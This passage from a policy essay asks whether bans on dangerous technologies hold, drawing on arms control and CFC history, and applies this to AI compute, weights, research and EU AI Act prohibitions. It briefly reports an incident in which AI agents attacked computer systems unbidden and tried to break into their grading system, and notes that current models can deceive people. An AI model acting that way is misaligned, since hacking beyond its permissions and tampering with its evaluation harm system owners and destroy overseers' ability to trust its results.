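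It is also hard to tell how long restraint can last, because most halts are either fairly recent or already over. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from a startup that works on automation, discusses human cloning and nuclear power but still maintains that bans "only delay the inevitable". Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which Sandberg discusses, similarly holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Examples of fifty-year halts can't refute these claims, because the claims set no deadline. But a fifty-year delay would matter a great deal to the people who lived through it. Heninger's evidence is mostly about halts of roughly that length, and he admits that history offers much less guidance on a pause of a thousand years.

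The historical record leaves so much room for interpretation that people can easily find the pattern they expect. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are best understood as subjective disagreements about the history of technological change, rather than about AI itself. Maas would include more cases, including premodern ones, because he thinks people dismiss awkward examples too quickly. That is a sensible way to learn how varied technological history has been, but it would not help estimate how often restraint succeeds, because the oldest cases have the poorest records.

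### What a better dataset would need

To estimate how often restraint works, researchers would have to choose cases before looking at how they turned out. They could take every technology that a fixed set of scientific journals described as dangerous in a given decade, or every bill to ban a technology introduced in certain countries. A small example is the count of 133 American state bills on geoengineering since 2023, most of which failed. It shows how often such proposals become law, but not whether the laws stop anything.

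For each technology, the researchers would record what people at the time thought it could do, who expected to profit, and when any halt began and ended in each country. To judge motives, they would need private records as well as public statements. At least two people should classify each case independently to see how often they disagree. The researchers should also follow each case for years, because systems that are dropped can return. Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many AI systems from their count because the developers had brought them back, sometimes in another city. Comparing the cases with similar technologies that nobody opposed would show how much delay is normal.

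Nuclear weapons come closest to this standard. Political scientists have recorded, year by year, which countries explored the idea of a bomb, tried to build one or succeeded, although they disagree about some of the dates. They can do this because they only have to check one technology in fewer than 200 countries. Nobody has a comparable list of all the technologies that people might have built.

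## What conditions make a prohibition hold?

We can't tell from lists of past cases how often restraint works, but scholars have compared cases to learn why some bans last and others collapse. Most of this research is about weapons. Some of it applies to companies and laboratories, though researchers rarely considered them.

### A simple compliance condition

Anyone bound by a ban can compare the likely gain from cheating with the likely loss. As an illustration, let p be the chance that others catch a cheater in time to do something about it. Let L be the cheater's loss if caught, and G the gain if nobody catches it. Both are measured against the result of complying. The party complies when

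p × L > (1 − p) × G

or, rearranged, when p > G / (G + L). If L is 50 and G is 10, p has to be above 0.17, so fairly lax monitoring is enough. If G is 1,000 and L is still 50, p has to be above 0.95. The numbers are invented, but they show why a ban on something nearly useless can survive poor monitoring, while a ban on something decisive needs almost perfect monitoring or a much larger penalty. If L also rose to 1,000, a p above one half would do.

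Detection deters few cheaters if governments do little in response, as in Syria. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organization sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Suppose inspectors detect nine violations in ten, but governments act on only half of those. Then p is 0.45 instead of 0.9, and with L at 50, the largest gain that the ban can deter falls from 450 to about 41.

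The condition leaves out false accusations, which make complying risky too. If inspectors accuse an innocent party with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f) × L > (1 − p) × G, and an f of 0.1 raises the threshold in the first example from 0.17 to 0.25. It also leaves out norms. Many scientists would refuse to make a germ weapon even if they were certain nobody would find out.

The most serious omission is probably the fear that others will cheat. Two governments that both want a weapon banned may still build it if each suspects the other of doing so, because being the only one to comply could be disastrous.

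### When inspection is itself a threat

Letting inspectors go everywhere would raise p, but governments seldom do it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) proposes that inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. This could explain why two rivals that are both about to arm seldom agree to keep their present balance of power and save the money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain it, since each could open its territory and prove that it was complying.

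In their mathematical model, one state can try to arm and another can watch it. In each round, the watching state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons. If it stays closed, the watching state has to rely on its own spies and satellites, and a deal is possible only when

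δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in a given round with probability λ. Success is worth W, being caught and punished is worth V, and δ discounts future payoffs. On the left, S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, which reveals the new weapons, or if it fails and the watching state detects it, which has probability τ. This condition extends the simple one above by replacing the fixed penalty with a reward that others can withdraw.

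Admitting monitors makes a state more open, but it can also improve the watching state's prospects in a war. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal can work. If inspections gave the watching state no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however large the temptation to cheat. That last result assumes that sufficiently open monitoring can detect cheating almost every time and costs very little.

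Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. That office was also responsible for hiding weapons programs, so the inspectors had good reason to go there. But Saddam also had reason to keep them out, because the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

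Between the world wars, the leading naval powers limited their battleships and aircraft carriers without inspectors, because nobody could secretly build a battleship. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted. One minister feared inspections would show France the "bareness of the cupboard" and destroy French confidence in British protection.

In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized they couldn't accept such inspections at their own secret sites. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, the Americans planned to use a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence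 than to protect military strength.

These cases show convincingly that fear of exposure can block a deal, but they are less useful for showing how often it does. The arms races in the three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman don't show that fear of exposure caused all of that spending. They also chose the periods themselves. Another plausible explanation for the missile treaty is that Mikhail Gorbachev, who badly wanted to cut military spending, came to power between the two rounds of talks.

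Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that one must first explain why adversaries negotiate at all, so verification may not be the first obstacle. Cameron (2020) thinks, in *What History Can Teach*, that the Cold War superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If so, some agreements may have lasted because they suited the two strongest states, and a technology that threatened neither state's position might not have received the same attention.

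### Technologies that are hard to police

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so being dual use can't by itself explain why governments limit some technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) proposes two properties that matter more. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted. The second is integration, or how widely armies and industries use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon will also see many unrelated secrets.

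Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed over time.

| Military and civilian versions | How widely used | Cases | Examples | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with few monitoring problems |
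| Easy to tell apart | Widely | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Hard to tell apart | Widely | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Space technology moved into it during the 1970s. Early satellites did few things, and American intelligence could tell what they were for, so in 1967 governments could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without setting up satellite inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans had no good way to prove that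 it wasn't one.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are at least as hard to tell apart, but the technology is isolated from the rest of a country's military, so an inspector at a power station learns very little about its tanks. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about reactors, but not that they would expose the country's defenses. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb.

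The study's broad coverage makes it more persuasive than a handful of chosen examples, but it has weaknesses. Five cases are not many for a claim about a dead zone, and one of them, modern biotechnology, produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory because the treaty has no proper verification. But if they accept either no agreement or a flawed one as support, it is hard to imagine a result that would have counted against them. The two theories also give different reasons why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in limiting missiles in 1972. In the same few years, spy satellites improved and the missiles moved into underground silos, which made them look different from space rockets. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the silos.

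For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict how people use them rather than who has them. Violations are then easier to observe, but only after the harm is done.

Lawmakers can also make a ban easier to police by forbidding harmless versions of the technology too. A broader ban leaves inspectors with fewer distinctions to make, but people also have to give up more. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s could have limited tank forces by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, if they had been willing to do without cars. The broad cloning bill of 1998 took the same approach.

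### The checklists

Legal scholars have approached the question by asking what successful weapons bans have in common. Crootof (2015) examined attempts to ban weapons from crossbows to blinding lasers, and identified eight traits that make success more likely:

- The weapon causes needless suffering.
- It cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.
- It is not very effective.
- Other weapons can do the same job.
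- The ban is clear and narrow.
- Earlier rules already cover the weapon or similar ones.
- Campaigners and the public care about it.
- Enough states, and the right ones, commit themselves.

Crootof doesn't think these matter equally. Campaigners say of almost every weapon that it causes needless suffering, so that argument alone achieves little.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, uses six criteria. Three of them, effectiveness, disruptiveness and notoriety, largely overlap with Crootof's concerns. The others are whether the weapon is new, whether armies have already deployed it, and whether military doctors can treat the wounds.

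Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that a ban's success depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. Whether states want a ban depends on how useful and how horrible they think the weapon is. Feasibility depends on a clear rule, states' ability to obey it and check on one another, and the number of states that have to cooperate. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. Governments broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement set up in 1985 to control exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has lasted.

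Crootof favors narrow bans, while Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban can be both narrow and complete if it covers all of a small category, as the ban on blinding lasers does. Treaties between the world wars took the opposite approach to submarines, allowing them but requiring them to warn merchant ships before attacking. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot, so the rule was almost impossible to follow in wartime. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

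Crootof's checklist has also had a small test. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she merged her list with Watts's into twelve conditions and found that only one, public campaigning, favored a ban on autonomous weapons. She had already predicted that states were unlikely to negotiate a successful ban. Eleven years after the paper, the members of the treaty on conventional weapons have still not agreed to negotiate one. That counts only modestly in her favor, because most proposed weapons bans fail, which made a pessimistic forecast fairly safe.

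The theories and checklists can be merged into seven conditions:

1. **Value forgone.** The parties expect to give up little.
2. **Substitutes.** Something else does most of the same job.
3. **Clear definition.** Everyone can tell what the rule forbids, and obeying it is practical.
4. **Detectability.** Others would notice a violation early, without learning too much else.
5. **Number of actors.** Only a few parties have to cooperate, and those that matter most have joined.
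6. **Stigma.** People regard the activity as shameful.
7. **Enforcement.** Violators can expect retaliation, lost trade, lost funding or some other real cost.

Some of the conditions affect one another. For example, good substitutes reduce the value given up, and a clear definition makes violations easier to detect. Stigma can result from a ban as well as cause one. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, rather than because a treaty forbids them.

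### Six cases against the list

The ratings below are rough judgments. They describe each ban as a whole, although conditions often differed between countries.

| | Blinding lasers | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines | CFCs | Recombinant DNA pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value forgone | Low | Low for nuclear powers | Medium | High for states that fear invasion | High | Low |
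| Substitutes | Good | Good for nuclear powers | Fairly good | Partial | Good, but more expensive | Other experiments |
| Clear definition | Yes | Depends on purpose | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detectability | Low before use | Very low | High for declared stocks | Medium | High | High for published work |
| Number of actors | Few | Few at first | Many | Many | Few producers | Few laboratories |
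| Stigma | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong among members | Moderate | Weak |
| Enforcement | Weak | Weak | Uneven | Weak | Strong | Informal |
| Did it hold? | Yes, so far | No, the Soviet Union cheated massively | Mostly, but not in Syria | Mostly, but five states left | Yes, with some cheating | Yes, for about seven months |

Scholars drew the checklists partly from the four weapons cases, so a good fit with those cases proves little. CFCs and recombinant DNA are better tests because the checklists were not based on them.

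No single condition seems necessary. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors or penalties, yet it has the best record of the four weapons bans, presumably because armies had little to gain by breaking it.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for the view that low military value is enough to make a prohibition hold. Western governments expected a country with nuclear weapons to have little use for germ weapons, and the Soviet program proved them wrong. Compliance depends on how valuable the banned technology looks to the party tempted to cheat, and outsiders can misjudge that badly. The simple compliance condition explains this case better, since even a small gain is tempting when p is close to zero. But it also predicts widespread cheating, and only a few treaty members are known or strongly suspected to have cheated. Norms and lack of interest probably kept most of the others from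 cheating.

The ban on chemical weapons has mostly held even though gas is useful. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat of gas alone forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. They think states hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. That would explain why armies that could retaliate with gas were safer than Syrian civilians, who could not.

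The ban on CFCs succeeded even though they were valuable. Substitutes and trade limits on countries that stayed out of the treaty explain part of this. The treaty's members also paid poorer countries to switch, which none of the weapons checklists includes as a condition. Coe and Vaynman's model does include payment, because the watching state rewards the other for not arming. The recombinant DNA pause fits the list reasonably well, although it lacked strong stigma and formal penalties, but it lasted only seven months, which makes it a limited test.

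The theories did not anticipate how the ban on mines would weaken. In 2015 Crootof thought mines might be an exception to the rule that states keep effective weapons, partly because the United States had promised to stop producing or acquiring them. Since then, the United States has supplied mines to Ukraine, and five members have left the mine ban treaty. Those five withdrew rather than cheat, so neither better detection nor heavier penalties for violations would have kept them in. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made mines more valuable to them, so a rating of "value forgone" made when they joined would have been out of date by 2025.

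## Does advanced AI meet those conditions?

Giving up advanced AI would be a great sacrifice, which counts heavily against a ban. But only a few companies can build it, and they need equipment that is hard to hide. Much also depends on what a rule would forbid. A limit on large training runs would be easier to enforce than a limit on how people use finished models, though probably harder to negotiate.

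### What developers and governments would give up

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's revenue, but frontier models are the core of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, and investors have paid for enormous data centers because they expect the models to keep improving. One of the largest, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Restrictions would also hurt customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

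Military value is harder to quantify, but the American strikes on Iran showed that armies already rely on AI to choose targets quickly. Only near-certain detection or a ruinous penalty would deter a government from cheating if it expected a secret superintelligence to make it dominant.

The gain from cheating shrinks if the government doubts that it could control what it built. Suppose its leaders see an even chance of losing control, and think that would be as bad as success would be good. Their expected gain from cheating is then zero, and even poor monitoring would be enough to deter them. Nuclear weapons do not act on their own, so nobody had this reason to give them up, and AI could be easier to ban in this respect. But leaders in both Washington and Beijing would have to believe that they could lose control, and so far there is little sign that they do.

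A limit on new models could also preserve most of AI's present value. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and developers could still train small ones for narrow tasks. These are decent substitutes for current uses, but not for the discoveries and military advantages that people expect from later models. Amodei argues that even a speed limit on self-improving AI would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

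The stock market offers a small test of this. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading. Investors evidently did not expect the delays to cost the company much.

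Some critics think this shows the delays are too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate, and Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The share price does not show whether investors would accept a slowdown that long.

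### What would count as a violation

A limit on training compute is easy to state, but people mostly worry about what a model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that standard tests often miss important abilities even after training, so regulators can't easily turn a test score into a legal limit.

Rules against self-improvement are at least as hard to define. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". If an engineer uses the new model to fix a slow program for sorting data, and the training team later adopts that program, the company and a rival could honestly disagree about whether this was ordinary maintenance or cheating.

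### Chips and uranium

Because AI capabilities are hard to define, many proposals would regulate hardware instead, using nuclear controls as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several compare advanced chips to enriched uranium and plutonium. Both are scarce inputs with few suppliers, so governments might use them to control a technology even after the know-how has spread.

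The comparison holds up well for chip manufacturing. Epoch AI explains that leading AI chips depend on a packaging process, run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, that places the processor and very fast memory side by side. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this packaging and memory by value in 2025. They used only about 12 percent of advanced processor dies, the slices of silicon that do the computing, because phones and ordinary computers need those too. An inspector looking for secret production of AI chips would therefore do better to watch packaging and memory plants than chip factories in general. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of the four designers' spending on chip components by the end of 2025, so a secret producer would have to obtain a lot of it.

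Ownership of finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Governments would also have trouble hiding large sites from satellites if they built anything similar to New Carlisle, which has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

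But computing power outside the five companies can grow even while its share of the world total falls. If the world total doubled every nine months over that period, the amount outside those companies grew about fourfold. Barnett worries about this amount, not the share, because a secret project needs only enough chips for one dangerous training run.

Once chips leave the factory, they are much less like uranium. Far more people use them, and they are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Data centers held about 20 million AI chips in July 2026, according to Epoch AI figures cited in the chip newsletter *Weekly*. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

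Inspectors would therefore spend much of their time in buildings that also handle unrelated business and, in some cases, military secrets. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI chips are widely used, and outsiders can't easily tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. States have reached almost no arms control agreements on technologies with both of these features.

It is also much harder to tell what a data center is doing than to find it. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, so in principle it could complete 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, in about an hour, whereas a reactor takes weeks or months to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Engineers have built prototypes of monitoring tools that might distinguish training from other work without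 exposing everything a customer does, but Barnett thinks these tools need to be made resistant to tampering by governments. If nobody trusted the monitors, governments could switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm that they were off, but everyone would then lose the use of existing models too.

Nuclear history is least useful as a precedent for controlling model weights. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with production records, but a company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copy survived. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

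Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ greatly but still finds the analogy useful, partly because it can warn people what not to copy. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China don't yet share a comparable view of AI. Nuclear history is therefore worth studying, but it gives little reason to expect a nuclear-style agency for AI to work.

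### Few companies, two rival states

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Few industries are concentrated enough to do that. Fairly few researchers can substantially advance the frontier, and Barnett thinks a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would struggle to keep it quiet.

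Many senior insiders say they want limits. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the startup Thinking Machines signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Decoder, although signatories' comments show they disagree about much. This makes AI look more like recombinant DNA than embryo research, where practitioners mostly resisted restrictions.

A pause would also be more useful now than when the Future of Life Institute called for one in 2023. Amodei thinks that pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones they had then. Current models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers could use the extra time to study how this happens and how to prevent it.

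The companies still can't easily act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each would fall behind if it slowed down and its rivals did not. The same is true of countries. Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The American companies' unreleased models may be further ahead, but if only the United States halted development for a year or more, it could easily lose its lead.

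Having only a few leading companies also creates a political problem. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained that under Amodei's plan "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the limits for everyone. The Soviet Union made a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. An agreement among the leaders is easier to reach, but trailing countries and companies may see it as the leaders' attempt to stay ahead.

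### Stigma and enforcement

Few people think training an AI model is shameful. Vermeer points out that Hiroshima, pictures of later bomb tests and the Chernobyl accident made the public fear nuclear technology in a way that they might never fear AI. In 2024 he thought a moratorium was unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks, but that an incident that made the public starkly aware of them might change this.

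One incident in 2026 partly met that condition. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that was grading their work. Amodei gives this as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down, and fears that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. But nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident has frightened experts more than voters. Public support for restrictions could also weaken as more people come to rely on AI for work or companionship.

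Governments could enforce limits on AI by refusing to sell chips to violators, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with countries outside it. But they would first have to want limits. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House wanted the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Barnett argues that leaders who were worried enough to stop their own companies would probably also be willing to punish other countries. That is plausible, but the American government has not stopped its own companies.

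### How governments could lose the option

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence. In his paper, he asks whether governments that do not want to restrain AI now could still do so later. He starts from a plan like Scher and colleagues', in which governments prohibit large training runs, move big groups of chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the limits easier to evade. He then lists 15 developments that could make this plan much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

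| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new methods, or models that become more capable by running longer; a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of its weights; the release of an AI that can operate and spread without people |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; many more factories make them; developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts to more countries, or the United States and China go to war |
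| Reversible | Someone defeats the chip monitors; AI companies gain political influence; governments refuse inspections; threats of punishment lack credibility |

Barnett classes company lobbying and governments' refusal to cooperate as reversible, though people who doubt that AI can be restrained often cite them. An election or a frightening accident could change either one quickly. But nobody can erase knowledge of a better training method or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

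Creating a dangerous model is an especially important step because training takes far more equipment than use. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. Governments can watch a modest number of large sites before the model exists, but afterwards they would have to watch every small group of chips that could run a copy. Barnett therefore thinks it is far easier to prevent such a model than to contain it.

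Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to take fairly cheap precautions now. They could require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips. The weakness of his argument is that it would justify acting early at almost any time, whatever the evidence. Still, these measures would help a government that only wanted to enforce milder rules.

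It may already be too late for the version of Barnett's plan that limits training but not use. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help people develop another model that could cause a catastrophe directly. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If some current models already meet Barnett's definition, their use would have to be limited too. It is hard to be sure that any do, because neither Barnett nor Amodei gives a precise test for how much help is too much.

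### A threshold that has to keep falling

Even a clear compute threshold becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Let r be the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. If the threshold starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, then to keep out the same abilities after t years it has to fall to

10²⁴ / rᵗ

Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The table shows the effect of this range over two years, using the H100 speed given above.

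| | Threshold | What could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 chips in about a month |
| After two years, r = 3 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP (ninefold lower) | 100 chips in about a month |
| After two years, r = 60 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP (3,600-fold lower) | One chip in about eight days |

At the low estimate, regulators would have a harder job but could probably still do it. At the high estimate, the rule would apply to students and small companies, so regulators would no longer have the advantage of watching only a few parties.

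Lawmakers can delay the need to lower the limit by setting it well below the level they think is dangerous. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the proposed limit. If dangerous abilities first appeared at that scale, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could stay unchanged for more than five years with r at 3, but for only about 18 months with r at 60.

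A ban would probably lower r, because researchers could no longer test ideas in large training runs and some would leave the field. Governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research, as Barnett acknowledges. But if existing AI systems could do the research, r might stay high even after people stopped doing it.

### Four possible targets

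A government could restrict AI research, large training runs, the release of model weights, or particular uses. The ratings below are rough judgments about AI at the end of 2026.

| | Research | Large training runs | Release of weights | Particular uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value forgone | High | High | Medium | Low for weapons of mass destruction, often high otherwise |
| Substitutes | Few | Existing models | Paid access to closed models | Depends on the use |
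| Clear definition | Poor | Good for compute, poor for capabilities | Good | Good if the use is narrow |
| Detectability | Low | Fairly high, but falling | High for public releases, low for theft | Low |
| Number of actors | Few at the frontier, many elsewhere | Few | Few | Potentially everyone |
| Stigma | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong for some uses |
| Enforcement | Difficult | Possible through chips and data centers | Useful only beforehand | Mostly after the harm |

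**Large training runs** fit the conditions best, except that they are valuable. As with CFC production, a few companies do the work in large facilities with specialized supplies. But more capable AI has no substitute as good as those that replaced CFCs.

**Research** is much harder to restrict. Inspectors could interview leading scientists about their work, but researchers can share a good idea in a short message, and governments would be reluctant to open secret military programs to their rivals. Unlike the academic scientists who joined past pauses, AI companies can also profit from methods they never publish.

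**The release of weights** is easy to define, and an open release is visible to everyone. But a penalty afterwards can't bring the weights back, and a ban on publishing them doesn't stop theft. A ban would also meet organized opposition. In July 2026, Nvidia and other large technology companies urged American policymakers not to ban open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Vermeer thinks governments might have the same trouble controlling open AI models as they had with encryption software.

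**Particular uses** are probably the easiest thing for governments to agree to ban. Amodei ranks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible international agreement. He considers shared testing before release harder, a speed limit on self-improvement harder still, and a full slowdown or pause the hardest. Ease of enforcement runs in nearly the opposite order, because inspectors can find a giant data center far more easily than one person misusing a model at home.

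A ban on uses is therefore practical mainly while companies keep the weights private, since they can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. Once a capable model can be downloaded, users can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Governments that prefer to restrict uses may still have to control which models are released and protect the others from theft.

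## Which AI restrictions already exist, and what do they show?

Governments have already banned some uses of AI. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips, and many American towns and counties have stopped new data centers. Few of the officials responsible were trying to slow AI development, but their rules are useful evidence of how AI restrictions work in practice.

### Uses the European Union forbids

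The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. Article 5 forbids eight practices and has applied since 2 February 2025.

| Forbidden practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Scoring people on their social behavior or character | Only if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
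| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality |
| Collecting face pictures from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Only if the collection is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Medical and safety uses are allowed |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, politics, union membership or sexual orientation | Some sorting of lawfully collected data is allowed |
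| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Police may search for certain victims, serious threats and suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval |

Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Act exempts military and national security uses, so it does not cover the autonomous weapons that diplomats are discussing in Geneva.

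Regulators could not impose fines for violating the EU AI Act's prohibitions until August 2025, and many governments missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities responsible. A year after the prohibitions began, no regulator had announced a fine under them. That could mean that companies were complying, since few of them in Europe had much to gain from social scoring, or that regulators were making little effort to find violations.

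Enforcement of older privacy law suggests that some violators will be difficult to punish. The American company Clearview AI built a database of billions of faces using a method that Article 5 now forbids. European privacy regulators had already fined it more than €90 million, but they have struggled to collect because the company has no office in Europe.

Governments can also test the limits of the law. In 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including the Budapest Pride march. Critics said this broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly police compare the pictures, because Article 5 restricts only "real-time" identification. The march went ahead that June, and police later said they would not penalize attendees.

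The list of banned AI practices can grow quickly after a scandal. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made huge numbers of sexualized pictures of real people, some of them apparently children. EU lawmakers were already amending the AI Act, mainly to delay other parts of it. In May, negotiators agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse, and gave companies until 2 December to comply. The scandal opened what Kingdon called a policy window, since a suitable bill was already moving and hardly any politician wanted to defend the practice.

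### Police facial recognition

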